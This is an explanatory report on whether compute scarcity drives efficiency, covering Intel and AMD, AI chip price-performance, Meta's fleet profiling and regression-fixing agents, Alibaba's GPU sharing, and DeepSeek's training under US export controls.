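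They built a model in which each company sets a price and a research budget every three months, and computer owners decide whether to upgrade now or wait for something better and cheaper. Spending more on research raises the chance of a faster chip. They chose the model's parameters so that its prices, market shares and rates of improvement matched the real averages, and then ran it again without AMD.

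Without a rival, Intel would have improved its processors 4.2 percent faster, shortening the time it took performance to double from about seven quarters to roughly 6.7. But prices would have been 50 percent higher, and consumers would have lost $12 billion a year.

Processors do not wear out, and 82 percent of computer purchases in 2004 were replacements. Intel therefore had to improve on the chips it had already sold, whether or not it faced competition from AMD. A monopolist could also charge more for each upgrade, which gave it more reason to invest in the next one. In further simulations that shut AMD out of part of the market, innovation was fastest when AMD was excluded from half of it. Nohria and Gulati found a similar pattern in the departments they studied, which innovated most with a moderate amount of slack.

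The result weakens any simple rule that pressure produces efficiency, but it concerns how fast firms invent better products. The iron ore mines sold the same ore before and after their crisis, and competition made them produce it with less labor. Goettler and Gordon did not test whether competition from AMD made Intel less wasteful in that way. They also never observed Intel without AMD, so the 4.2 percent depends on their model, and their data end just as clock speeds stopped rising.

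The model predicts the opposite if first-time buyers arrive fast enough, because upgrades then matter less. The AI chip market may be closer to that case. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so most new chips add to the stock instead of replacing old ones. If so, the model implies that a stronger rival could make Nvidia innovate faster, though nobody has estimated this for AI chips.

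### Performance per dollar and per watt

Epoch AI estimates performance per dollar by adding up the peak speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and dividing by what buyers paid. From 2023 to 2025 it grew by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent, doubling every 1.7 years. The measure multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits in them, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long shows no gain. Recent progress has therefore not depended only on shorter numbers. Performance per dollar grew about 6 percent a year from 2023 until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Since the early 2010s, it has grown 32 percent a year, doubling about every 2.5 years.

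Prices distort the comparison between companies. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 gave 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much. Epoch AI uses the price Google pays its manufacturing partners but the price Nvidia charges its customers, so Nvidia's profit margin accounts for much of the gap. Competition could cut that margin and raise performance per dollar for buyers without any improvement in the chips.

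Estimates of energy-efficiency growth are less consistent. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a doubling time of two years. Epoch AI's 2026 overview repeats the 40 percent but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies only 29 percent a year. Its example of a threefold gain between Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and B200 of 2024 implies 32 percent. *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (gu-log, 2026) reports figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which performance per watt at 8 bits rose 47 percent from the H100's generation to Blackwell and 83 percent from Blackwell to its successor, Rubin. If these secondhand figures are right, efficiency gains have sped up even though there is less left to gain from lower-precision number formats.

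These measures all count arithmetic, which is often not what limits a chip. To write each token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, a chip reads every weight the model uses from memory but multiplies each one only once, so memory speed limits how fast it can write. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

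Owners of chips that improve this quickly still have a reason to put off tuning software, as rational delay predicts. But most major AI companies say they cannot buy as many chips as they want, and that shortage gives them a reason to tune it sooner.

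## Savings found in large data centers

Meta runs its software on millions of servers in its own data centers, so unlike the makers of desktop programs, it pays for the hardware and electricity its software wastes. A saving of 0.1 percent across a million servers frees 1,000 machines. In his SiliconANGLE guest column *Why the next wave of AI startups won't optimize infrastructure* (2026), Paul Williamson argues that startups, by contrast, sensibly build with whatever is quickest to use and turn to efficiency only when costs or delays become a problem.

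### Profiling a whole fleet

A profiler interrupts a program at intervals and records its stack trace, which lists the function running at that moment and the chain of functions that called it. In an example from *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a function that appears in 8 of 100 traces accounts for about 8 percent of processor time. The standard error of a share p measured from n traces is √(p(1 − p)/n), so for this function the error falls from 2.7 percentage points with 100 traces to 0.14 points with 40,000.

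Engineers usually profile one program at a time. *Google-Wide Profiling* (Rus, Ren and Shi, 2010) reports that Google profiled programs continuously across its data centers with negligible overhead. Combining the results reveals uses of processor time that are each too small for any one team to notice. A later Google study of more than 20,000 machines, *Profiling a warehouse-scale computer*, found that low-level code shared by many programs took up nearly 30 percent of processor cycles. Cutting that code's processor use by 10 percent would save about 3 percent of cycles across the fleet.

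Meta's system, Strobelight, runs on all its production servers and combines 42 profilers. In Meta's example, a service on 1,000 servers needs 40,000 traces an hour. Strobelight starts by profiling rarely, then adjusts the rate the next day based on how many traces it collected. It picks the times at random, because profiling every server at noon would hide how traffic changes over the day. A separate system then translates each trace into function names, source files and line numbers, so engineers can find the code responsible for resource use.

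### One missing ampersand

One of Meta's largest advertising services kept making unnecessary copies of a list of data because someone had left out an ampersand in its code. In C++, the language of many of Meta's largest services, a programmer can use an ampersand to give an existing list a second name. If the ampersand is missing, the program copies the whole list instead.

The program still gave correct results, so ordinary tests could not catch the mistake. Tools that inspect source code can find such copies, but they cannot show whether a copy runs once a day or millions of times a minute. The waste from this kind of mistake often grows gradually with traffic, without a sudden jump that would alert anyone.

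A performance engineer searched Strobelight's data for one function that makes such copies and found one on a heavily used path in the advertising service. After checking that the copy was unintended, he added the ampersand, and Meta estimated the saving at 15,000 servers a year. Yoon and colleagues put the group of services that deliver ads at roughly a million servers, so the saving was about 1 or 2 percent of that group.

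The waste lasted because the mistake was hard to find. Rational delay does not explain it, because the repair cost almost nothing. If a server costs $2,000 a year to own and run, the change saved $30 million a year, enough to pay about 150 engineers at $100 an hour. Like the Indian mill owners, the company lacked information, and Strobelight made that information easy to get.

Meta also uses the profiles for profile-guided optimization. Strobelight records which way programs recently went at each branch, and Meta feeds these records to its compilers and to a tool that rearranges compiled programs. Meta continuously collects the records for its 200 largest services. The optimization cuts some services' processor cycles by up to 20 percent, which reduces the number of servers they need by 10 to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut in cycles makes a program 1.25 times as fast, equal to almost six years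 of compiler progress at 4 percent a year, but this is the best case, and Meta gives no average. The Linux Foundation's *Meta's Strobelight Leverages eBPF to Reduce CPU Cycles and Server Demands* omits "some" and "up to" from its list of results.

### Waste that keeps arriving

A performance regression is a change that makes software slower or more expensive to run. Tens of thousands of developers make thousands of changes every workday to the code on Meta's main platform for PHP, a language used for websites. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports about 800 regressions a year on Meta's serverless platform, which runs developers' code without requiring them to manage servers. The median regression raises processor use by only 0.048 percent. About a tenth add between 0.005 and 0.01 percent each, but together they would waste around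 4,000 servers. Eight hundred regressions of the median size would raise processor use by 38 percent in a year, and the true total would be higher because a few are much larger.

Small increases in processor use are hidden by a service's normal variation, so Meta's detection system, FBDetect, looks at individual functions. If a function that accounts for 0.1 percent of a service's processor use starts using 5 percent more, the service's total rises by only 0.005 percent. In one month, the first pass flagged about 4 million apparent changes on the PHP platform, and later filters reduced them to 217 reports. Developers confirmed 49 as real and 21 as false alarms, closed 123 without saying which they were, and did nothing about 24.

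Some real regressions are not slack, because new features may need more computing. Yoon and colleagues examined 61 regressions that FBDetect could not trace to a cause. Of these, 28 had no clear cause, most often because developers had added a new feature through many separate code changes.

Some slack is therefore continually replaced as new code adds waste. The amount present at any time is roughly the amount added each year multiplied by how many years it lasts. If new code adds waste equal to 40 percent of a company's necessary computing each year, and each piece lasts a year, the company has 40 percent waste. If engineers fix each piece within a month, it has about 3 percent. Faster repair lowers the level once, and the company must keep up that speed to stay there. FBDetect only keeps the PHP platform's efficiency from falling, but each year it catches regressions that could otherwise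 waste more than half a million servers, about as many as the platform uses.

### Engineers' time as the bottleneck

By April 2026, FBDetect was catching thousands of regressions a week at Meta. Investigating one could take an engineer about ten hours, which Meta says its AI agents can cut to about 30 minutes. If 2,000 regressions a week needed investigation, that would reduce the work from 500 full-time jobs to 25.

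When FBDetect traces a regression to a code change, an agent looks up the affected functions and the changed lines, then follows written instructions based on the experience of senior engineers. If the program has begun logging too much, for instance, the agent may make it log only a sample of events. The agent proposes a fix and asks whoever made the original change to review it. Other agents look for savings in older code, such as storing a result that a program keeps recalculating. These agents remove slack because they mostly apply known methods, whereas Google's AlphaEvolve searches for new algorithms.

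Meta says engineers' time was the bottleneck because developing new products came first. Before the agents, engineers either reversed a change that had caused a regression, which slowed development, or left the waste in place. Wages alone do not explain why they left waste in the largest services. A regression of 0.005 percent on half a million servers wastes 25 machines, or $50,000 a year at $2,000 each, while a fix that takes ten hours at $100 an hour costs $1,000. Hiring more people to make such fixes would have saved money, so either Meta valued its engineers' work on new products far above their pay, as Stigler might have argued, or it could not find enough specialists, or it was careless with money.

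The agents' economic benefit is clearer for small services. A 0.5 percent regression on 64 servers wastes about $640 a year. That easily justifies half an hour of investigation, but not ten hours. Meta expects AI to eventually handle most of these small cases.

### Sharing GPUs at Alibaba

Alibaba's Model Studio sells access to thousands of language models. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 779 of them and found that 94 percent received only 1.35 percent of the requests but took up 17.7 percent of about 30,000 GPUs. Each model had its own GPUs because a GPU can answer quickly only if the model is already in its memory. A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for two or three models of average size.

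Earlier systems loaded a model when a request arrived and kept it in place until the answer was complete. If M models each receive λ requests a second, and each request takes T seconds, the average number of models in use at any moment is

M × (1 − e^(−λT)),

because e^(−λT) is the chance that a model has received no request in the past T seconds. For 100 models, with λ = 0.037 and T = 16.8 seconds, about 46 are in use. The service then needs about 46 GPUs for only 3.7 requests a second, a load that a few GPUs could handle if every request went to the same model.

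Aegaeon switches models between tokens instead of between requests. Alibaba aims to produce the first token within 10 seconds and each later one within a tenth of a second. A GPU generates tokens faster than that, so it can get ahead on one user's answer, load another model, and return before the first user runs out of text to read. Switching could take tens of seconds at first. Xiang and colleagues cut the delay by up to 97 percent, to under a second, by reusing software already running and keeping models ready in the server's main memory. In tests, each GPU that was writing answers could serve up to seven models.

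Alibaba then moved 47 models to Aegaeon and reduced the GPUs serving them from 1,192 to 213, a cut of 82 percent. Average utilization (the share of GPU capacity in use) was 48 percent over a 70-hour period, compared with 13 to 34 percent across the old setups. That rise explains at most a 3.6-fold reduction in GPUs, but the number fell 5.6-fold. The old total may have included spare GPUs that Alibaba kept for busy periods and failures.

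The 82 percent applies only to a small part of Alibaba's business. If the company could save as much on every rarely used model, it would free about 15 percent of the 30,000 GPUs. Popular models already keep their GPUs busier, and under the strictest time limits tested, Aegaeon did no better than an older system that kept two models on each chip. Sharing GPUs was an established idea, but switching between tokens was new, so part of the saving came from a new discovery. Xiang and colleagues present Aegaeon as a way to cut costs, so it is weak evidence of how a chip shortage affects efficiency. Other companies have gained less from sharing. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, raised its use of GPU memory only from 42 to 48 percent, according to *Harvest* (2026).

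### How busy AI chips are

Reports of low GPU use often measure different things. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) monitored 319 GPUs at a university for ten days in 2024. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster for developing language models. Palazzolo's article in The Information, *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, reports a rate of GPU use from an internal memo at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which covered about 500,000 GPUs. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) surveyed 102 people who work at or advise larger organizations.

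| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheinberg and colleagues | Average share of each GPU's computing units in use | 29% |
| Sheinberg and colleagues | Average share of GPU memory in use | 16% |
| *SAKURAONE* | Median GPU utilization, jobs on 17 to 32 servers | 98.4% |
| *SAKURAONE* | Median GPU utilization, jobs on 1 or 2 servers | 23.4%, 17.7% |
| The Information | Share of theoretical peak arithmetic at xAI | about 11% |
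| VentureBeat | Companies running AI in production whose GPUs idle at least half the time | 81% |

The standard Nvidia tool reports the share of time a GPU is doing anything, so a program that uses only one of a chip's 108 computing units can register as 100 percent busy. xAI's figure is much stricter because it measures useful arithmetic as a share of the chips' theoretical maximum. Nobody reaches 100 percent on that measure, and a researcher at a rival company told The Information that most developers struggle to exceed 40 percent. If 40 percent is the best that known methods allow, xAI could have done about 3.6 times as much useful arithmetic with the same chips. The true factor could be smaller, because training comes in bursts, and chips may sit idle while researchers study the results of one experiment and plan the next.

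At the university, GPUs stood idle while people waited. The median wait was nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several. Users reserve whole GPUs for a fixed time, but only about a fifth of these requests came within a factor of two of the job's actual running time. Half of the jobs used less than 5 percent of a GPU's computing units on average. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) reports that Alibaba had plenty of idle GPUs in total, but they were scattered across machines, lacked matching processors or were held by reservations.

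Scarcity can make this worse, since people who fear they will not get chips later have a reason to keep more than they need. A Chinese report on VentureBeat's surveys, 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), attributes some of the idle capacity to panic buying during the chip shortage. It adds that employees often prefer the best models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which their employers cannot run on their own GPUs. Some companies also keep GPUs in reserve for busy periods. The surveys rely on respondents' accounts of their own companies, so they are weaker evidence than the university's measurements.

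### What company figures leave out

Meta says its efficiency program has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power, enough for hundreds of thousands of American homes. The company does not say when it began counting or how much power it uses, so the percentage saved is unknown. Three hundred megawatts would be 10 percent of a 3-gigawatt fleet but 3 percent of a 10-gigawatt one. The total also includes savings from before the AI agents were introduced, so how much the agents added is unclear.

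Meta also does not report how many of the agents' fixes engineers rejected or later reversed, or how many investigations found nothing. Its research papers do include counts of false alarms and of reports that developers ignored.

Savings from prevented regressions are especially hard to check because nobody can observe the waste that was avoided. Meta estimates how many standard machines each regression would have wasted in the following years. The true saving is smaller than this estimate if developers would have noticed the problem themselves or replaced the code six months later.

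A saving in computing may not reduce the number of servers. Meta improved the system that runs its advertising models partly by spreading requests more evenly, for example by picking two servers at random for each request and sending it to the less busy one. Meta describes this kind of tuning as well understood in the industry, although other parts of the project took much more experimenting. After the project, the same machines could do 35 percent more work. Meta used the extra capacity to handle growing demand, so the saving would not have shown up in its server count. If demand had stayed constant, Meta could have retired about a quarter of the servers.

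## Chinese AI developers under chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, while American companies kept buying as many as they could get. This is the closest thing there has been to an experiment in compute scarcity, though an imperfect one, because Chinese companies kept finding chips by other routes. It produced the most famous efficiency claim in AI in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its language model V3 and reported that the training run had cost $5.6 million.

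### What the H800 lacked

In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that it could no longer sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. It designed the H800 for Chinese customers to stay within the October 2022 export rules. The US government restricted the H800 in October 2023 and a weaker successor, the H20, in April 2025. These dates come from *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025), a study of whether discarded mining chips could ease the chip shortage.

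The H800 did the arithmetic of AI training as fast as the H100, but Nvidia slowed its connections to other chips. Eight GPUs in a server exchange data through links called NVLink. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek engineers, reports that Nvidia cut the speed of these links from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. Traffic between servers goes over a slower network, at about 50 gigabytes a second for each GPU. Training a large model requires constantly moving data between chips, so slow links can leave chips idle.

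### How DeepSeek trained V3

A conventional, or dense, language model uses all its parameters for every token, while V3, a mixture of experts, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion. Many of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token, in addition to one that every token uses. Training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense model Llama 3.1 405B. If a router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. DeepSeek therefore adjusted the router after every training step to make it slightly less likely to pick overused experts and slightly more likely to pick underused ones.

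DeepSeek also reduced the memory a model needs to generate text. A model stores a set of numbers for each earlier token and refers back to them to produce each new one. V3 stores only a compressed version of each set, which takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs 7 gigabytes for this and Llama needs 52, which is more than half the memory of an H800.

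The third method was training mostly with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. To protect accuracy, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale factor, much as Nvidia's researchers had done for 4-bit formats. The H800 also rounded too heavily when adding long columns of 8-bit products, with an error of almost 2 percent in one test. DeepSeek's program therefore moved the partial sums into 32-bit storage after every 128 additions. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result. Nvidia's chips had supported 8-bit training for some time, but Zhao and colleagues know of no earlier open large model that used it.

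The last group of methods dealt with the slow links. A token's eight experts are usually on different GPUs, and with a simple schedule V3 would have spent about as long communicating as computing. The engineers wrote a schedule, DualPipe, in which each GPU does the arithmetic for one batch while data for another batch are in transit, which at best doubles the speed. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The token is sent over the slow network once to each server, and NVLink passes it to the right GPUs within each server, so it crosses the slow network at most four times instead of eight. To make full use of both kinds of link, the engineers wrote parts of the program in the chip's low-level instructions and set aside 20 of each GPU's computing units just to move data.

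### The $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model's total training compute at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost $5.576 million. The main training run, on 14.8 trillion tokens, used about 96 percent of the GPU-hours.

The technical report states that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and all test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. If those experiments had used four times as much compute as the final run, computing alone would have cost $28 million. The figure also excludes salaries, and it is not the purchase price of the cluster's GPUs, which would have been about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 a chip. Commentators who compared it with a rival's yearly budget were setting the cost of one training run against the spending of a whole company.

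The GPU-hours also give a rough idea of where the savings came from. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens at 250 billion operations each takes 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over the main run's 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is about 390 trillion operations per second per chip, or 19 percent of the H800's peak at 8 bits and 39 percent of its peak at 16 bits. V3 used both formats, so the true share lies somewhere between. The researcher who spoke to The Information about xAI put the practical ceiling for most developers at about 40 percent. DeepSeek's chip utilization was therefore not unusually high, despite all the tuning, and V3 was cheap mainly because it needed less arithmetic.

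### Whether scarcity caused the efficiency

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (January 2025) argued that the controls had backfired and that "scarcity fosters innovation". It said that companies with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them well, whereas DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not get ahead by adding more hardware. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) likewise holds that hardware limits forced Chinese developers to pursue efficiency.

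DeepSeek's own account partly supports the claim that export controls drove its efficiency gains. It designed a network that could connect 16,384 GPUs but deployed just over 2,000, because of what Zhao and colleagues call "policy and regulatory constraints". It also limited each token to experts on four servers because the H800's links between chips are slow. But mixture of experts, compressed memory and 8-bit training save as much on an H100 as on an H800, and mixture of experts adds to the traffic between chips. A general shortage of chips or a wish to spend less could have motivated all three.

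*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, based on counts of research papers on topics such as compression and efficient inference. After the 2022 controls, Chinese output on these topics rose relative to American output. However, the study compared numbers of papers, not shares of each country's research, so its measure would also rise if China's output grew at the same rate on every AI topic. China's AI research was growing quickly in those years, so the result is weak evidence that the controls changed its direction.

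Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argue the opposite in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They say efficiency was rising everywhere, and American companies were also producing smaller, cheaper models. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 A100s before the controls began. An A100 does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H800, so by that measure those chips equalled about 3,200 H800s, more than the cluster that trained V3. DeepSeek could use them for the experiments its later savings depended on. The H800 itself existed because the export rules were loosely drawn, and DeepSeek would have had a much harder time with H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance.

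Lin and Heim add that scarcity cuts the number of ideas a company can test, and that if less compute produced better research, poor startups would lead the field. The startup argument is less persuasive for DeepSeek, which had an intermediate level of resources, like the most innovative departments in Nohria and Gulati's study. It had fewer chips than OpenAI but many more than a startup. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, called the "embargo on high-end chips" his company's main constraint. His remark doesn't refute Brookings, since a binding constraint should push a company to economize, but it suggests that DeepSeek would have gained more from extra chips than from what the shortage taught its engineers.

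Alibaba's work also suggests that scarcity alone did not produce V3's efficiency. The controls applied to every Chinese developer, but Alibaba's main open model of late 2024, Qwen2.5-72B, was dense. It needed 394 billion operations per token, more than V3, though it had about a ninth as many parameters. The controls explain DeepSeek's work on communication well, but the skill and interests of its engineers better explain the rest of V3.

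### Ahead of the trend or on it

Epoch AI estimates that V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the training compute usual for comparable models. It nonetheless judged the improvement not "highly unusual", because the compute needed for a given level of performance had been falling about threefold a year. Whether that holds depends on which older model serves as the baseline:

| Baseline | Released before V3 by | V3's saving in compute | Saving expected at 3× a year |
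|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 months | 5× to 6× | about 7× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 months | about 10× | 1.6× |

The GPT-4 row uses outside estimates of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP because OpenAI never published a figure. V3 also outscored the original GPT-4, so it saved somewhat more compute at equal ability than the table shows. By this measure, V3 was on the trend or moderately ahead of it.

DeepSeek V3 was far more efficient than Llama, but Llama is a weak baseline because Meta had chosen a dense design although researchers had published mixture-of-experts methods years earlier. The ratio of operations per token, 2,448 to 250, accounts for nearly the whole tenfold difference. Much of DeepSeek's saving therefore came from slack in Meta's design, though training such a large mixture-of-experts model smoothly took new work on routing and scheduling. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost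 of training frontier AI models* calls V3 extremely good for its compute, but reports that some specialists doubt how much of it was new, since supercomputer programmers had long done similar tuning.

The trend is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× Per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to catch up with an earlier model fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A tenfold saving takes about two years at the threefold rate but seven to ten months at MIRI's rates. V3 led the models whose developers publish their compute, but nobody outside OpenAI, Google or Anthropic knows whether it led theirs.

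### Chinese models after V3

DeepSeek's next major model, V4, came out in April 2026. Its larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), processing a text of a million tokens takes 27 percent of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needed, and 10 percent of the memory. V4 merges the stored numbers of neighboring tokens, and some layers use only the most relevant merged entries.

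DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit, apparently an unwanted workaround, and wrote a finer schedule that overlaps communication with computation by sending and computing small groups of experts in turn. The schedule ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as programs without the overlap, and the engineers tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

DeepSeek economized in response to scarcity, but it also scaled up training. It trained V4 on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3, with a third more active parameters. That implies a roughly threefold increase in training arithmetic in 16 months.

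V4 also shows how the controls hinder developers. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) relays Chinese press reports that a move from Nvidia's software to Huawei's, along with a serious training failure in mid-2025, delayed the model. Reports conflict on which chips trained it. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek credited Huawei's Ascend processors, while ChinaTalk concludes that the company still trained on Nvidia's. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* cites a Reuters report in which Huawei said its chips did part of the smaller version's training.

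The supply of Chinese chips was small. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, which ChinaTalk equates to one week of American production after adjusting for quality. DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for its larger model as for its smaller one, citing a lack of high-end compute.

DeepSeek estimated in its own report that V4 was three to six months behind the best American models, and about level on agent tasks with open models from two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Ahmed warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) that the gap could widen to nine months.

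The warning followed a change in the rules. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the US government published a worldwide framework for AI exports in January 2025 and rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect. A November 2026 rule closed a large gap by requiring data centers outside the United States to get a license before selling Chinese clients significant computing power. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that such centers supplied about 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI compute. Inside China, Nvidia had stopped shipping its H200 chip despite some American licenses, and the country's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was running at 98 percent of capacity. DeepSeek and other buyers faced waits of over a year for the newest Chinese chips.

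The first reactions were delay and rationing. Tencent said its next models might take longer, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data center plans. Lim (2026) reports in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that DeepSeek, the company best known for efficiency, began cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for people who do not pay. A company can impose a cap within days but needs months to develop a more efficient model, so these reactions are still weak evidence of how companies will respond in the longer term.

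Until then, chips had been only partly scarce. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips, several hundred times as many as in the cluster that trained V3. They infer the smuggling partly from trade statistics, in which the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Ordinary servers and goods that pass legally through third countries account for some of the difference.

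### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do it with their own models. DeepSeek used it to give V3 some of the reasoning ability of its R1 series and to combine several specialist models into V4. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models, whose makers restrict using the outputs to build competing models.

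In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an American official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

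If the official is right, part of the apparent efficiency is compute that American companies paid for. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one with a tenth of the training compute, but would have needed four times that much without training on American models' outputs. Better methods then account for a factor of 2.5 and distillation for the other 4. Developers usually use such outputs in the final stage of training, which for V3 took 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2 percent of the total, so distillation could improve a model's scores while adding little to its published cost. It is unknown how much V3 benefited from American models, if at all.

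Distillation cannot explain all of V3's efficiency, however, because it does not reduce the operations or memory the model needs per token. Other developers can check both figures because DeepSeek published the model. Distillation does make it unclear how capable V3 would have been without it, for the same amount of arithmetic.

Stopping distillation alone might have shown whether it was the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed. If it was, the gap should have widened again quickly. But The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the American government and American AI companies restricting both chips and distillation in the same month. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether losing chips or losing distillation caused it.

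### A shortage for one country and a shortage for all

A worldwide hardware slowdown would differ from the export controls mainly because no developer could borrow from one with more compute. While Chinese companies were short of chips, American companies kept running large experiments and publishing some of the results, and their models were available to distill. DeepSeek's engineers had learned from years of Western work on mixtures of experts, and Meta's engineers could in turn learn from DeepSeek's paper. If every developer had to cut back, there would be fewer new methods to share. AI developers as a whole would therefore probably cope less well with a worldwide slowdown than Chinese developers have with the controls.

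Other differences point the opposite way. Chinese companies could smuggle chips, rent them abroad or hope for a change of policy, so they had less reason to tune their software than companies would have if chips stopped improving everywhere and none could expect relief. Chinese compute also kept growing, though more slowly than it would have without the controls, so this case doesn't show how developers would respond if compute stopped growing.

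V3 is strongest as evidence of slack. In 2024 a skilled team with 2,048 second-choice chips could match a leading open model with a tenth of that model's training compute, mostly by using methods that others had published or that the team could work out within about two years. But a developer can switch from a dense model to a mixture of experts only once. Many leading open models already use the design, so a developer facing a slowdown today would start with less slack than Meta had in 2024 and would need new ideas for more of its compute savings.

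## How language-model training became more efficient

By most estimates, the compute needed to train a language model of a given ability has fallen several-fold a year. Developers invented new methods, adopted methods that others had published, and found better text to train on. They also kept making their training runs larger, which increased the benefit of a few methods they already used. A hardware slowdown would cut off the gains from larger runs first.

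### Measuring the fall in compute

Estimates of algorithmic progress track how much compute developers need to train a model to a fixed level of capability. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI estimated that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an efficiency gain of 1.7-fold a year. In 2024, a team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. The compute requirement halved every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year.

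*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates, which imply halving times of six months and seven and a half months. They support the first estimate less than they seem to, because one was a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the other was based on the falling price of running models, not on training compute.

Ho's group later tried a different method. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. No single test covers a long enough period, because each is too hard for old models and too easy for new ones. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

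capability = k × ln(compute) + b.

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, in three generations of its Llama series. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for the same capability fell about sixfold a year.

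The estimate depends heavily on k. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold fall, because the formula attributes more of the observed progress to algorithms and data when extra compute helps less. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 to 50. The method also holds k constant over time, which assumes that no improvement helps large models more than small ones.

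In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho collected estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency, which ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so most estimates are based on a few models, and such small samples can give absurd results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models would give a 240-million-fold gain in a year.

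The statistics are also biased because developers with the best algorithms tend to train the largest models, and a regression can attribute the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill, an economist, calculated that the true growth rate could therefore be as low as one-ninth of the 2024 estimate. Most of the estimates also omit improvements in the later stages of training, which have driven much of the recent progress in reasoning.

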